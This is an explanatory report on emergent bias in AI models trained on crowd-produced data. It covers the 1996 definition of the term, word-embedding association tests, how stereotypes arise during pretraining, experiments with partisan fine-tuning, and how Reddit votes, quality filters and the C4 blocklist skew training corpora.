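# Emergent bias in AI systems that learn from collective social data

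## What is emergent bias, and what is collective social data?

Emergent bias in an AI system is bias that nobody designed into it. The idea has become important because today's AI systems learn largely from material that ordinary people produced for each other, such as posts, comments, encyclopedia edits, votes and clicks. From this material, a system picks up grammar and facts, but also opinions about people, places and groups. Its makers collect far more material than they could read, so they never choose those opinions one by one.

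Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham found a simple case in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Their study, *The Silicon Gaze* (January 2026), draws on more than 20 million questions, each of which, Phoenix New Times explained, compared two places on a subjective quality. ChatGPT ranked Mississippi the laziest US state, with the rest of the South close behind, Gizmodo reported. The researchers also compared 91 large US cities on topics such as food, politics and business climate, according to Axios in *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). Worldwide, wealthier Western regions did better on questions ranging from beauty to safety, a pattern that mirrors long-standing biases in the data, according to the University of Oxford (2026).

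There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI decided that Mississippians are lazy. Gizmodo guessed that the source was a "Couch Potato Index" that The Washington Post published in 2015, which ranked southern states highest based on television hours and fast-food restaurants. This is only a guess, since the training text must contain many other remarks about the South. The study's questions offered only two places, which forced the system to rank one above the other, so the results establish that the system has a bias but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

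### The 1996 definition

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced the term "emergent bias" in their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, a review of ten years of research, credit them with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems. The word "bias" originally carried no blame. Ghosh and Wilson trace it to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, where an uneven weight makes the ball curve. Statisticians still use it neutrally, for the gap between an estimate and a standard.

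Friedman and Nissenbaum define bias in moral terms. They call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

Discrimination counts as bias only if it is both systematic and unfair. A lending program that always turns down people with poor repayment records discriminates systematically, but on relevant grounds, so it is not biased. A random fault that rejects one reliable borrower is unfair to that borrower, but it is not bias because it follows no pattern.

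In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) describes two cases that show why the second condition matters. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically by surname, then were slow to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical group of a huge mathematics course. All but one of the roughly 80 students whose surnames began with Z were Asian, but the hall had the same light, paper and desks as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. The same sorting rule produced unfair discrimination only in the school case, where access to a scarce good depended on it.

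### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. One of their recurring examples was the reservation system that travel agents used to book flights. These systems list flights in ranked order, and an airline near the top of the screen sells more tickets.

Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system. In their summary of the scheme in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) note that this bias can come from a person with influence over the design or from society at large, and that it mostly enters without conscious effort. But it can also be deliberate. American Airlines built a booking system that boosted its own flights, and its president told the US Congress that this was the purpose.

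Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from trying to turn human matters into something a computer can process. A screen that lists airlines alphabetically gives American an advantage over United, whatever its programmers intended, and the advantage grows if the screen has room for only a few flights.

The two authors illustrate emergent bias with a hypothetical reservation system for a group of airlines that all fly domestic routes. Its ranking rule places trips with both legs on one airline above trips that switch airlines halfway. This does no systematic harm among domestic carriers, since each of them can offer both legs. Then the operators open the system to international airlines. A foreign carrier usually has no right to fly passengers between two cities inside the country, so its customers must change to another airline for the domestic leg, and the rule always ranks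 those trips lower. The bias appears without any change to the rule, because the system now includes airlines its designers did not have in mind.

Friedman and Nissenbaum trace emergent bias to two sources, and the booking screen illustrates both. One source is new knowledge in society that the system's design cannot incorporate. Suppose we learn that wheelchair users regularly miss connections of under an hour. A ranking by total travel time that cannot account for this finding will keep putting trips they are likely to miss at the top of their list.

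The other source is a mismatch between the expected users and the real ones. They may differ in expertise. A travel agent knows to look past the first screen, but someone booking from home may not, and may end up with worse flights. They may also differ in values. Ranking flights by speed alone suits business travellers but works badly for a community that cares more about keeping a large family on one plane. Stinson mentions a starker mismatch from the 1996 paper, in which a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

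Their real cases follow the same pattern. The program that places US medical graduates in hospitals dates from a time when few married couples looked for posts together. As more women entered medical school, more couples applied. The algorithm used the higher-rated partner's location choices first, and the other partner often got a post low on their own list.

A single bias can fit more than one of these kinds. Stinson's test case is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected jolts during car rides and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the app failed to make repairs fairer. One could call this bias preexisting because unequal wealth came first, technical because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent because the designers misjudged who would have one. Stinson concludes that the classification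 is a good start but too coarse, and proposes asking separately where in a system a bias occurs and who is responsible for it. This separation is useful for the rest of this report because somebody may be responsible for failing to foresee a bias even if nobody chose it.

### How the word widened

Under the 1996 scheme, the Mississippi result is preexisting societal bias, not emergent bias. People held the stereotype long before ChatGPT existed, they wrote it down, and the model learned from what they wrote.

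Much recent writing would still call it emergent. Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, uses "emergent biases" for biases that arise from the interaction between biased training data and a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This usage follows research on large models, where "emergence" refers to abilities that appear though nobody programmed them. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on removing bias from language models, describes bias as emerging from statistical regularities in the training data, together with the model's architecture and the procedure that picks its words.

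Another extension of the term stays closer to the original. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, start from Friedman's wording but treat emergent bias as a product of feedback. In their example, police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, the patrols produce more arrests in the same streets, and the new records send still more patrols there, whatever the true crime rate. The bias still arises in use, but knowledge, users or values need not have changed. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite the three kinds of bias from 1996 but then call bias in general an emergent property of whole human-machine systems, which would make every bias emergent.

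Dobbe and colleagues complained in 2018 that most work on fairness in machine learning looked only at preexisting bias in data, and Simon and colleagues repeated the complaint two years later. Part of the field now calls that preexisting bias "emergent," the name of a kind it had neglected. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ghosh and Wilson that 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of bias. Two papers that report "emergent bias" may therefore be about different things, so it helps to distinguish three senses.

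In the strict sense, emergent bias is unfair bias that arises only in use, when knowledge, users or values differ from what the designers assumed. The airline ranking is one example. Another is a language model whose training text stops at a certain date and which still reproduces the attitudes in that text after society's attitudes have changed. Ferrara classes this as one of the "temporal biases" in the data, but it fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's meaning of emergent bias because it becomes unfair only as the world changes.

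In the broad sense, emergent bias is any bias that a system acquires from data or interaction without anyone designing it in. This includes the Mississippi stereotype and biases that a system picks up after release, as when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the platform X in July 2025. It doesn't include the airline ranking, because programmers wrote that rule themselves.

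Novel bias is a bias about groups that was not in the training data and forms from the system's own experience. It is the rarest of the three in the literature and the hardest to establish, because researchers have to rule out that the bias was already in the data. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports a related result, though it concerns errors of decision-making rather than bias about groups. One such error is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The study found that language models can infer a human preference from behaviour that has no logical connection to preferences, and so end up biased even where the people in the data were not.

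This report covers all three senses. None of them settles the separate dispute over whether an accurate regularity can count as bias at all.

### Collective social data and the stages of training

Collective social data is text, images, votes, clicks and ratings that many people produce for their own purposes rather than to train a machine. For example, someone complains on a forum about a bad holiday and forty readers vote the complaint up, a volunteer corrects a date in an encyclopedia article, a teenager clicks on a video, or a customer gives a toaster two stars. A curated training set differs in that identifiable people selected, labelled or wrote its contents in order to train a system.

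Much of this material is opinion and may not always be factual, as *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) notes of the web pages, articles and forums behind most language models. It is also an imperfect record of what people think, because the platform limits what they can express. Dobbe and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which replaced ratings of one to five stars with a simple "like". A viewer who found a film passable could once give it three stars. Under the new system the viewer has to choose yes or no, and the recommendation software learns from this less detailed response.

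Recommendation software of this kind can learn directly from clicks and likes, and keep updating itself as they come in. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually follows a little more probable, and repeats this across billions of sentences. No one labels which sentences are true, fair or meant as a joke during pretraining.

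According to Ferrara, such text includes news sites, blogs, Wikipedia, books, posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, chat logs and comment sections. Developers get much of it from Common Crawl, a public collection of text from billions of web pages. Another well-known collection, The Pile, combines 22 smaller ones, including scientific articles and books. Developers filter out spam, explicit material and low-quality pages, but at this scale some unwanted content gets through.

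Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write sample answers and compare the model's own answers, choosing the better ones. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The data for this stage is mostly curated, and there is far less of it than in pretraining.

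Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as built up in layers: the training text, the tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before every conversation), the application around the model and the live conversation. A bias that a user encounters could come from any of these layers.

The evidence suggests that stereotypes come from the bottom layer, pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured how often several language models favoured stereotypes as they were trained. The bias appeared very early in pretraining, before any rater had compared two answers. This was around the time when gains on general tests of language ability began to level off. The bias then stayed roughly flat through post-training, with minor shifts for some types. Post-training may still change what users see, since a model can keep a preference between two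 sentences but learn not to express it in a chat.

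## How do a crowd's attitudes get into a model?

Written language carries attitudes through explicit statements and through patterns in word use. *Word Embeddings and Human Cognition*, a chapter on how language conveys social meaning, gives the example of a child who hears that men make better scientists than women and may come to believe it. If people mention men near words about science more often than women, anyone who reads enough of their text can also learn to associate science with men, even if no sentence states the link.

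The second route is harder to block, because a filter that can delete insults and sweeping claims can't easily remove a difference in how often words occur together.

### Words as vectors

According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, the contexts in which people use a word capture much of its meaning. A program can apply this idea by counting how often words occur near each other. Suppose that in some collection of text, "salary" occurs near "meeting" nine times and near "nursery" once. "Paul" occurs near the same two words eight times and twice, and "Lisa" twice and eight times. Each word's two counts can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for "Paul" and "salary" and 0.35 for "Lisa" and "salary".

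Nobody in this invented collection wrote that Lisa earns less than Paul. The program compares the words that surround "Lisa" with those that surround "salary," so it can measure how closely the two are related even if they never appear in the same sentence.

Real systems count far more words and then compress the counts. GloVe, a popular method of the 2010s, counts how often words occur within ten words of each other and compresses those counts into about 300 numbers per word. Researchers call each word's list of numbers a vector, and the vectors for a whole vocabulary a word embedding. Compression makes associations that are faint in the raw counts show up more clearly in the vectors.

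### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a test for prejudice. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association, even one that people would not state aloud. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction time with the cosine between two vectors.

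The test takes two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names. It also takes two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A positive score means that w is closer to the career words. The test statistic compares the two sets of names:

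s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y)

The effect size, d, puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) ÷ (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y)

Here is a small example with invented cosines, in which "salary" and "office" are the career words and "home" and "wedding" the family words.

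| Name | salary | office | home | wedding | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Mike | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 |
| Sarah | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |

The male scores add up to 0.40 and the female scores to −0.40, so the test statistic is 0.80. The two means, 0.20 and −0.20, differ by 0.40. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.26, gives an effect size of 1.55.

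To see whether chance could produce such a result, the test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least as large. Four names split into two pairs in only six ways, including the real one, so the example is too small to rule out chance. Caliskan and colleagues used eight names on each side for this comparison, which allows 12,870 groupings.

### What the test found

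Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors that the method's developers had already computed from 840 billion words of Common Crawl. They looked for published association tests on general social attitudes that came with usable word lists and reproduced every finding they tried.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
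| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease temporary, physical disease permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
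| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The directions match in every row, but the researchers warned that the sizes are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in the last column are words, not people. The effect size can never exceed 2, and it would still be 1.55 if every score in the worked example shrank to a tenth of its size. A high value therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

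Word vectors also show a racial preference that had been measured in hiring. In an earlier field experiment, economists sent nearly 5,000 identical résumés to 1,300 job advertisements, changing only the names, and candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues tested the names from that experiment and found that the vectors associated the European American names more strongly with pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words.

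They then scored 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. A similar test of names used by both sexes gave a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census data. The same vectors thus encoded both a preference for white-sounding names and fairly accurate labour statistics. Both came from the same counts, and nothing in the method distinguishes prejudice from information.

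The same happens with text from outside the web. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) found gender stereotypes in vectors built from conversations of children and adults, books, films and television, across more than 600 personality traits and 300 occupations. Caliskan and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that a system that learns enough about language to understand and produce it will also acquire the historic associations of the culture that uses it.

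### From associations to predictions

A chatbot works by predicting the next word, not by comparing cosines. Pretraining reduces the model's average loss, where the loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

Training a model to reduce its loss when predicting what people write moves its probabilities towards the proportions in which they use different words. Suppose that people complete a phrase about a town with "lazy" 70% of the time and "friendly" the other 30%. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, and one that gives "lazy" 90% has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "lazy" exactly 70%, so giving both words equal probability makes its predictions worse. In practice, few phrases recur often enough for a model to learn them one at a time.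 It has to generalise from similar contexts, so an attitude can spread to sentences nobody has written before.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* checked this account against real training text. Its test material consists of sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly the group word goes together with each of the two descriptions in samples of the text that the model had learned from. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

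PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measure is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they appear together more often. The researchers then tested whether the model was more biased towards the stereotype for pairs with more uneven word counts, after accounting for word frequency and sentence length.

This relationship was absent at the start of training, when the models' parameters were random. It was consistently present from the 2,000th training step onward in both models tracked this way, one of which trained for 143,000 steps. The models' general skill at predicting words rose over the same period. This is still a correlation, but we would expect this timing if models learn stereotypes as part of learning the language.

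The training text does not fully determine a model's biases. The same study compared ten versions of a small model, trained on the same data and differing only in their random starting conditions. Overall stereotype scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point on each of two benchmarks. But on one benchmark, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points between versions. Some of that spread may be noise because the category is small, but the results suggest that a crowd's text determines a model's overall level of bias more than it determines any particular prejudice.

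### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) went beyond correlation by changing the text models were trained on. They studied social identity bias, which is more general than a stereotype about any one group. Social psychologists have long found that people favour their own group (ingroup solidarity) and distrust others (outgroup hostility), even when the groups are arbitrary, such as admirers of Klee and admirers of Kandinsky.

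Researchers had 77 language models write 2,000 sentences each, half starting with "We are" and half with "They are". For 56 of the models, those opening words were the whole prompt. Most chat models produced repetitive sentences from the opening words alone, so the researchers gave them an instruction and a random web sentence as context. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then used a regression to compare the sentiment of the "We are" and "They are" sentences, controlling for length and variety of vocabulary.

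With the bare prompt, 52 of the 56 models showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Across the models, the odds of being positive were 93% higher for a "We are" sentence than for a "They are" sentence, and the odds of being negative were 115% higher for a "They are" sentence. The differences in probability are smaller than these percentages suggest. If 20% of "We are" sentences were negative (odds of one to four), 115% higher odds would mean that about 35% of "They are" sentences were negative, not 43%.

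For a human baseline, the researchers took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four large web datasets used for pretraining, including The Pile, and analysed them in the same way. These sentences also showed the bias, with ingroup sentences 68% more likely to be positive and outgroup sentences 70% more likely to be negative. Of the models, 44 did not differ statistically from the human average on ingroup solidarity, and 42 did not differ on outgroup hostility.

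These findings all concern English. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found the same kind of asymmetry in Chinese models. Written Chinese also has a separate feminine form of "they", which English lacks, and the paper found that several models produced more toxic sentences with it than with the default form.

#### Training on partisan posts

The second study by Hu and colleagues is more informative about where a model's attitudes come from. They fine-tuned models from three families, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller and narrower body of text. Here the task was still next-word prediction, with no labels or ratings, and they trained each model on the posts for a single pass.

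After fine-tuning, every model showed more ingroup solidarity and much more outgroup hostility. "They are" sentences were 550% more likely to be negative than "We are" sentences, up from 83% before. On the illustrative base of 20% used above, the share of negative sentences would rise from about 31% to about 62%. Ingroup solidarity rose from 86% to 361%. Before fine-tuning, the smallest GPT-2 had written that "they" were capable of acting as an agent of change. The version trained on Republican posts wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic version wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters".

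To find out which posts were responsible, the team fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 seven times on differently filtered text. One run used all the text. Three runs removed half of the positive sentences about "us", half of the negative sentences about "them", or half of both. The other three removed all of these sentences, in the same combinations. Removing half made little difference, while removing all of one kind lowered the bias further. With both kinds completely removed, the model was about as biased as the original GPT-2 or less so, and it showed almost no ingroup solidarity, even though its training text still included many partisan posts.

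This is good evidence that the sentences caused the bias, but it is limited because the filter removed the same type of sentence that the model was later asked to write. The experiment shows that a model learns how a crowd talks about "us" and "them" from sentences about "us" and "them". It did not test whether hostile posts without those words would have a similar effect. The weak effect of halving also suggests that a filter that misses many of the relevant sentences would achieve little.

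Finally, the team searched two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The models' ingroup sentences were 80% more likely to be positive, and their outgroup sentences were 57% more likely to be negative. Users showed a similar ingroup bias (86%) but more outgroup hostility (158%). Some of the models' hostility may therefore have been a response to what users had just written.

### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

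Hu and colleagues would have preferred to train models from scratch on text without these biases, but that was too expensive, so they used fine-tuning instead. An advantage of fine-tuning is that they could compare a model with itself, with only the posts changing between the two measurements.

But the fine-tuning is an unrealistic test, because the model is trained only on partisan posts during that stage, and the stage comes last. In pretraining, the same posts would be scattered among recipes, court rulings and football reports, and much other text would follow them. The experiment cannot show how much hostility the posts would produce under those conditions, or how much of the bias in the original models came from social media.

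A second problem is that the fine-tuned models were small, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Hu and colleagues did compare models of different sizes within 13 families, and found that ingroup solidarity didn't increase with size and outgroup hostility increased only very slightly. That is mildly reassuring about how biased larger models are, but it doesn't show how strongly they would react to new data.

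The closest evidence on pretraining itself comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which compared 25 models of one billion parameters, each pretrained on a different mix of text. The results were much less consistent than those of the GPT-2 experiment. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. On one benchmark, keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. The overall pattern of biases stayed much the same across the mixes.

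The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues removed every sentence of the kind they were testing for, while the pretraining comparison removed whole sources or low-ranked pages and left the same associations in the rest of the data. If a stereotype appears across most of the web, a model trained without Reddit will still have many examples to learn it from.

To see why stereotype scores had barely moved during post-training, the same researchers looked inside small models from three families. They scrambled the word for the group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored parts of the model's internal state from an undisturbed run. Restoring states from the pretrained version brought back the post-trained version's preference about as well as restoring its own states did, and the reverse also worked. Post-training had evidently left the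 learned association in place. The study's models had at most 13 billion parameters, so applying this finding to the largest current systems is an extrapolation.

### Can anyone trace a bias to its source?

Researchers have had some success tracing a model's bias to the text it was trained on. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, which barely overlap. They used other language models to label each document's political leaning and its position on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They then gave the trained models 239 statements from European voting-advice applications and collected 2,160 answers to each.

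The positions in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the models. The correlation was already strong in two of the three models before any post-training. For the third, Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, so a small part of the text may be enough to give a model its politics.

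The researchers describe the link as an association, not a cause. The training sets agreed with one another at 0.96, so any of these models should match a training set it never saw almost as well as its own, and the correlation can't show which text is responsible. *StereoTales* (2026), which examined 23 models from 10 providers, also leaves the source unclear. A quarter of the harmful associations it found appeared in at least half of the models, and 12 of the 23 linked being Jewish with working in finance. This overlap suggests a common origin, which could be similar pretraining text, similar post-training or both.

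Tracing a bias to particular documents is much harder. The only sure way to find out whether a document changed a model's answer is to retrain the model without it and compare. Attribution methods estimate the effect instead. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes two altered copies of a model, one adjusted towards a particular output and one away from it. The training documents on which the two copies' losses differ most are the likely influences. The estimates agreed well with the results of retraining from scratch.

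Such checks take a lot of computing time. Retraining to validate the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Attribution methods also capture different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) concludes that relying on a single type may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, and warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

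The first two of these studies deal with facts, style and grammar. Stereotypes are probably harder to trace to particular documents. A model may learn an obscure date from a handful of pages, but a stereotype can rest on millions of sentences that each contribute almost nothing, so removing any one document may make no visible difference. Tracing stereotypes to whole sources is more realistic, and Ceron and colleagues point to recent work on Chinese state media in an open training set.

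Tracing a model's attitudes to their source requires access to its training data. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, note that nearly all the research they review on bias in language models comes from people outside the major companies, who cannot see the training data or the models' internals. They ask companies to disclose their data sources and release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Without these, nobody outside OpenAI can test, for example, whether a "Couch Potato Index" influenced ChatGPT's opinion of Mississippi.

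## How does bias from crowd data differ from bias in a curated training set?

A curated training set reflects the judgements of the few people who selected or labelled it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that the output of Perspective, a popular hate speech detector, matches the attitudes of conservative, white, female raters, who tend to see African American dialects as more toxic. Labels from other people might have led to different output.

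The bias in collective social data, which has no panel of raters, depends mostly on who takes part, how much they write and how popular their posts become. The table compares social data with curated data, each in its pure form.

| | Curated training set | Collective social data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects | A small team and its labellers | Everyone who posts, links or votes, then whoever writes the filters |
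| Who speaks | Writers the team hired or chose | Whoever takes part, above all the frequent posters |
| How much each item counts | As much as the team decides | More if similar posts are common, and often more if people liked it |
| Documentation | Standard templates exist | Usually sparse, with authors unknown |
| Change over time | None until someone revises it | Constant, as users, events and platforms change |
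| Who is responsible | The people who chose and labelled the items | Nobody for the crowd's overall mix, but developers for how they collect and filter it |

### Participation and popularity

Suppose a town council proposes closing the main street to cars. Of the 1,000 people who use the town's online forum, 900 support the plan and 100 oppose it. Each supporter posts about it once, while each opponent posts 20 times. A developer then collects the forum's posts as training data and, to filter out junk, keeps only those with at least three upvotes. The opponents visit daily and upvote each other's posts, so 60% of their posts pass, compared with 20% of the supporters' posts.

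| Stage | Opponents | Supporters | Opponents' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Posts | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |
| Posts with at least three upvotes | 1,200 | 180 | 87% |

The two effects multiply the opponents' starting odds of 1 to 9. Posting 20 times as often raises the odds to 20 to 9, and passing the vote threshold three times as often raises them to 60 to 9, or 87% of the sample. Collecting more data would not help, since a sample from ten towns like this one would also show 87% opposition. Even if nobody lied or tried to mislead it, a model trained on these posts would predict that people oppose the plan.

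Now suppose the developer instead hires five townspeople at random and has each write the same number of posts. There is a 59% chance that none of them opposes the plan, in which case the data leaves out the minority entirely. If one of them does, the minority gets 20% of the posts, twice its real share. This error comes from having so few writers, so hiring more people at random would shrink it, but hiring more of the same sort of person would not.

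Real participation can also be very unequal. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that relatively few editors produce most of Wikipedia's content.

### Reddit votes and GPT-2

Most real training sets combine crowd data and curation. A well-known early example is WebText, the 8 million web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's tally of votes. It describes these pages as "curated/filtered by humans" and treats the votes as a sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

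A crowd cast the votes, but not to choose material for a language model. OpenAI's staff chose the website and the vote threshold. A third group, often professional journalists, wrote the pages.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues studied an open replica. Just 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and The Guardian supplied the most, at about 1.5% each, and most of the other leading sites were also British or American news outlets. Reddit users wrote few of the words, but their tastes affected which articles GPT-2 learned from. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative.

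The votes also influenced the next model, GPT-3. OpenAI took most of the model's training text from Common Crawl and kept the pages that most resembled its trusted sources, which included WebText. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021).

### Whose writing passes a quality filter?

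Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. The filter is a classifier that learns which words and phrases distinguish "good" text (Wikipedia, books and the WebText replica) from random web pages. It then gives any new page a probability of being high quality.

They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers that they could match to local statistics. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Average scores rose by about one percentage point when local home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the effects were larger. The study estimates that a school in a fully urban county, with degrees held by 60% of local adults, would score about 12 points higher than a school in a fully rural county where 10% of local adults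 had degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. All these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election also scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter's scores for about 9,900 articles from factually reliable outlets did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from unreliable ones, and a large difference would have been hard to miss in samples of that size. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both Pulitzer Prize-winning non-fiction and amateur fan fiction.

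The study has data on places rather than individual pupils, and its newspapers are not a random sample. Still, it shows how a curator's choice can spread. OpenAI picked a few sources as models of good writing, and the filter applied that standard to billions of words written by other people.

### The C4 blocklist

A simpler filter deletes any page that contains a forbidden word. Google researchers used one to build C4, a corpus of 365 million web documents from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Their list of "bad" words had originally kept a search engine from suggesting obscene completions.

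Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 30 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 of these, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed documents. Some of these documents were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

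The researchers also estimated each document's dialect with a model built from tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

The final corpus was 97.8% White-aligned English and 0.07% African American English. The blocklist explains only a little of that gap. Based on the removal rates, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 without the blocklist. The rest of the gap must come from who publishes on the web, from C4's other filters, or from the dialect model itself, which may fail to recognise the dialect in text longer than a tweet.

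The blocklist is close to a case of emergent bias in the strict sense. In a search box, a missing suggestion means the user types a few more characters. When developers used the same list to choose training data, it removed whole documents by and about particular groups, a result its compilers had no reason to expect.

### Newer filters

Later audits found that filters differ in whose mentions they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same Common Crawl samples and counted mentions of named people in the text each one removed. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter modelled on WebText instead removed a larger share of mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). It also worked poorly as a safety filter, removing about 45% of all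 sentences but keeping 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

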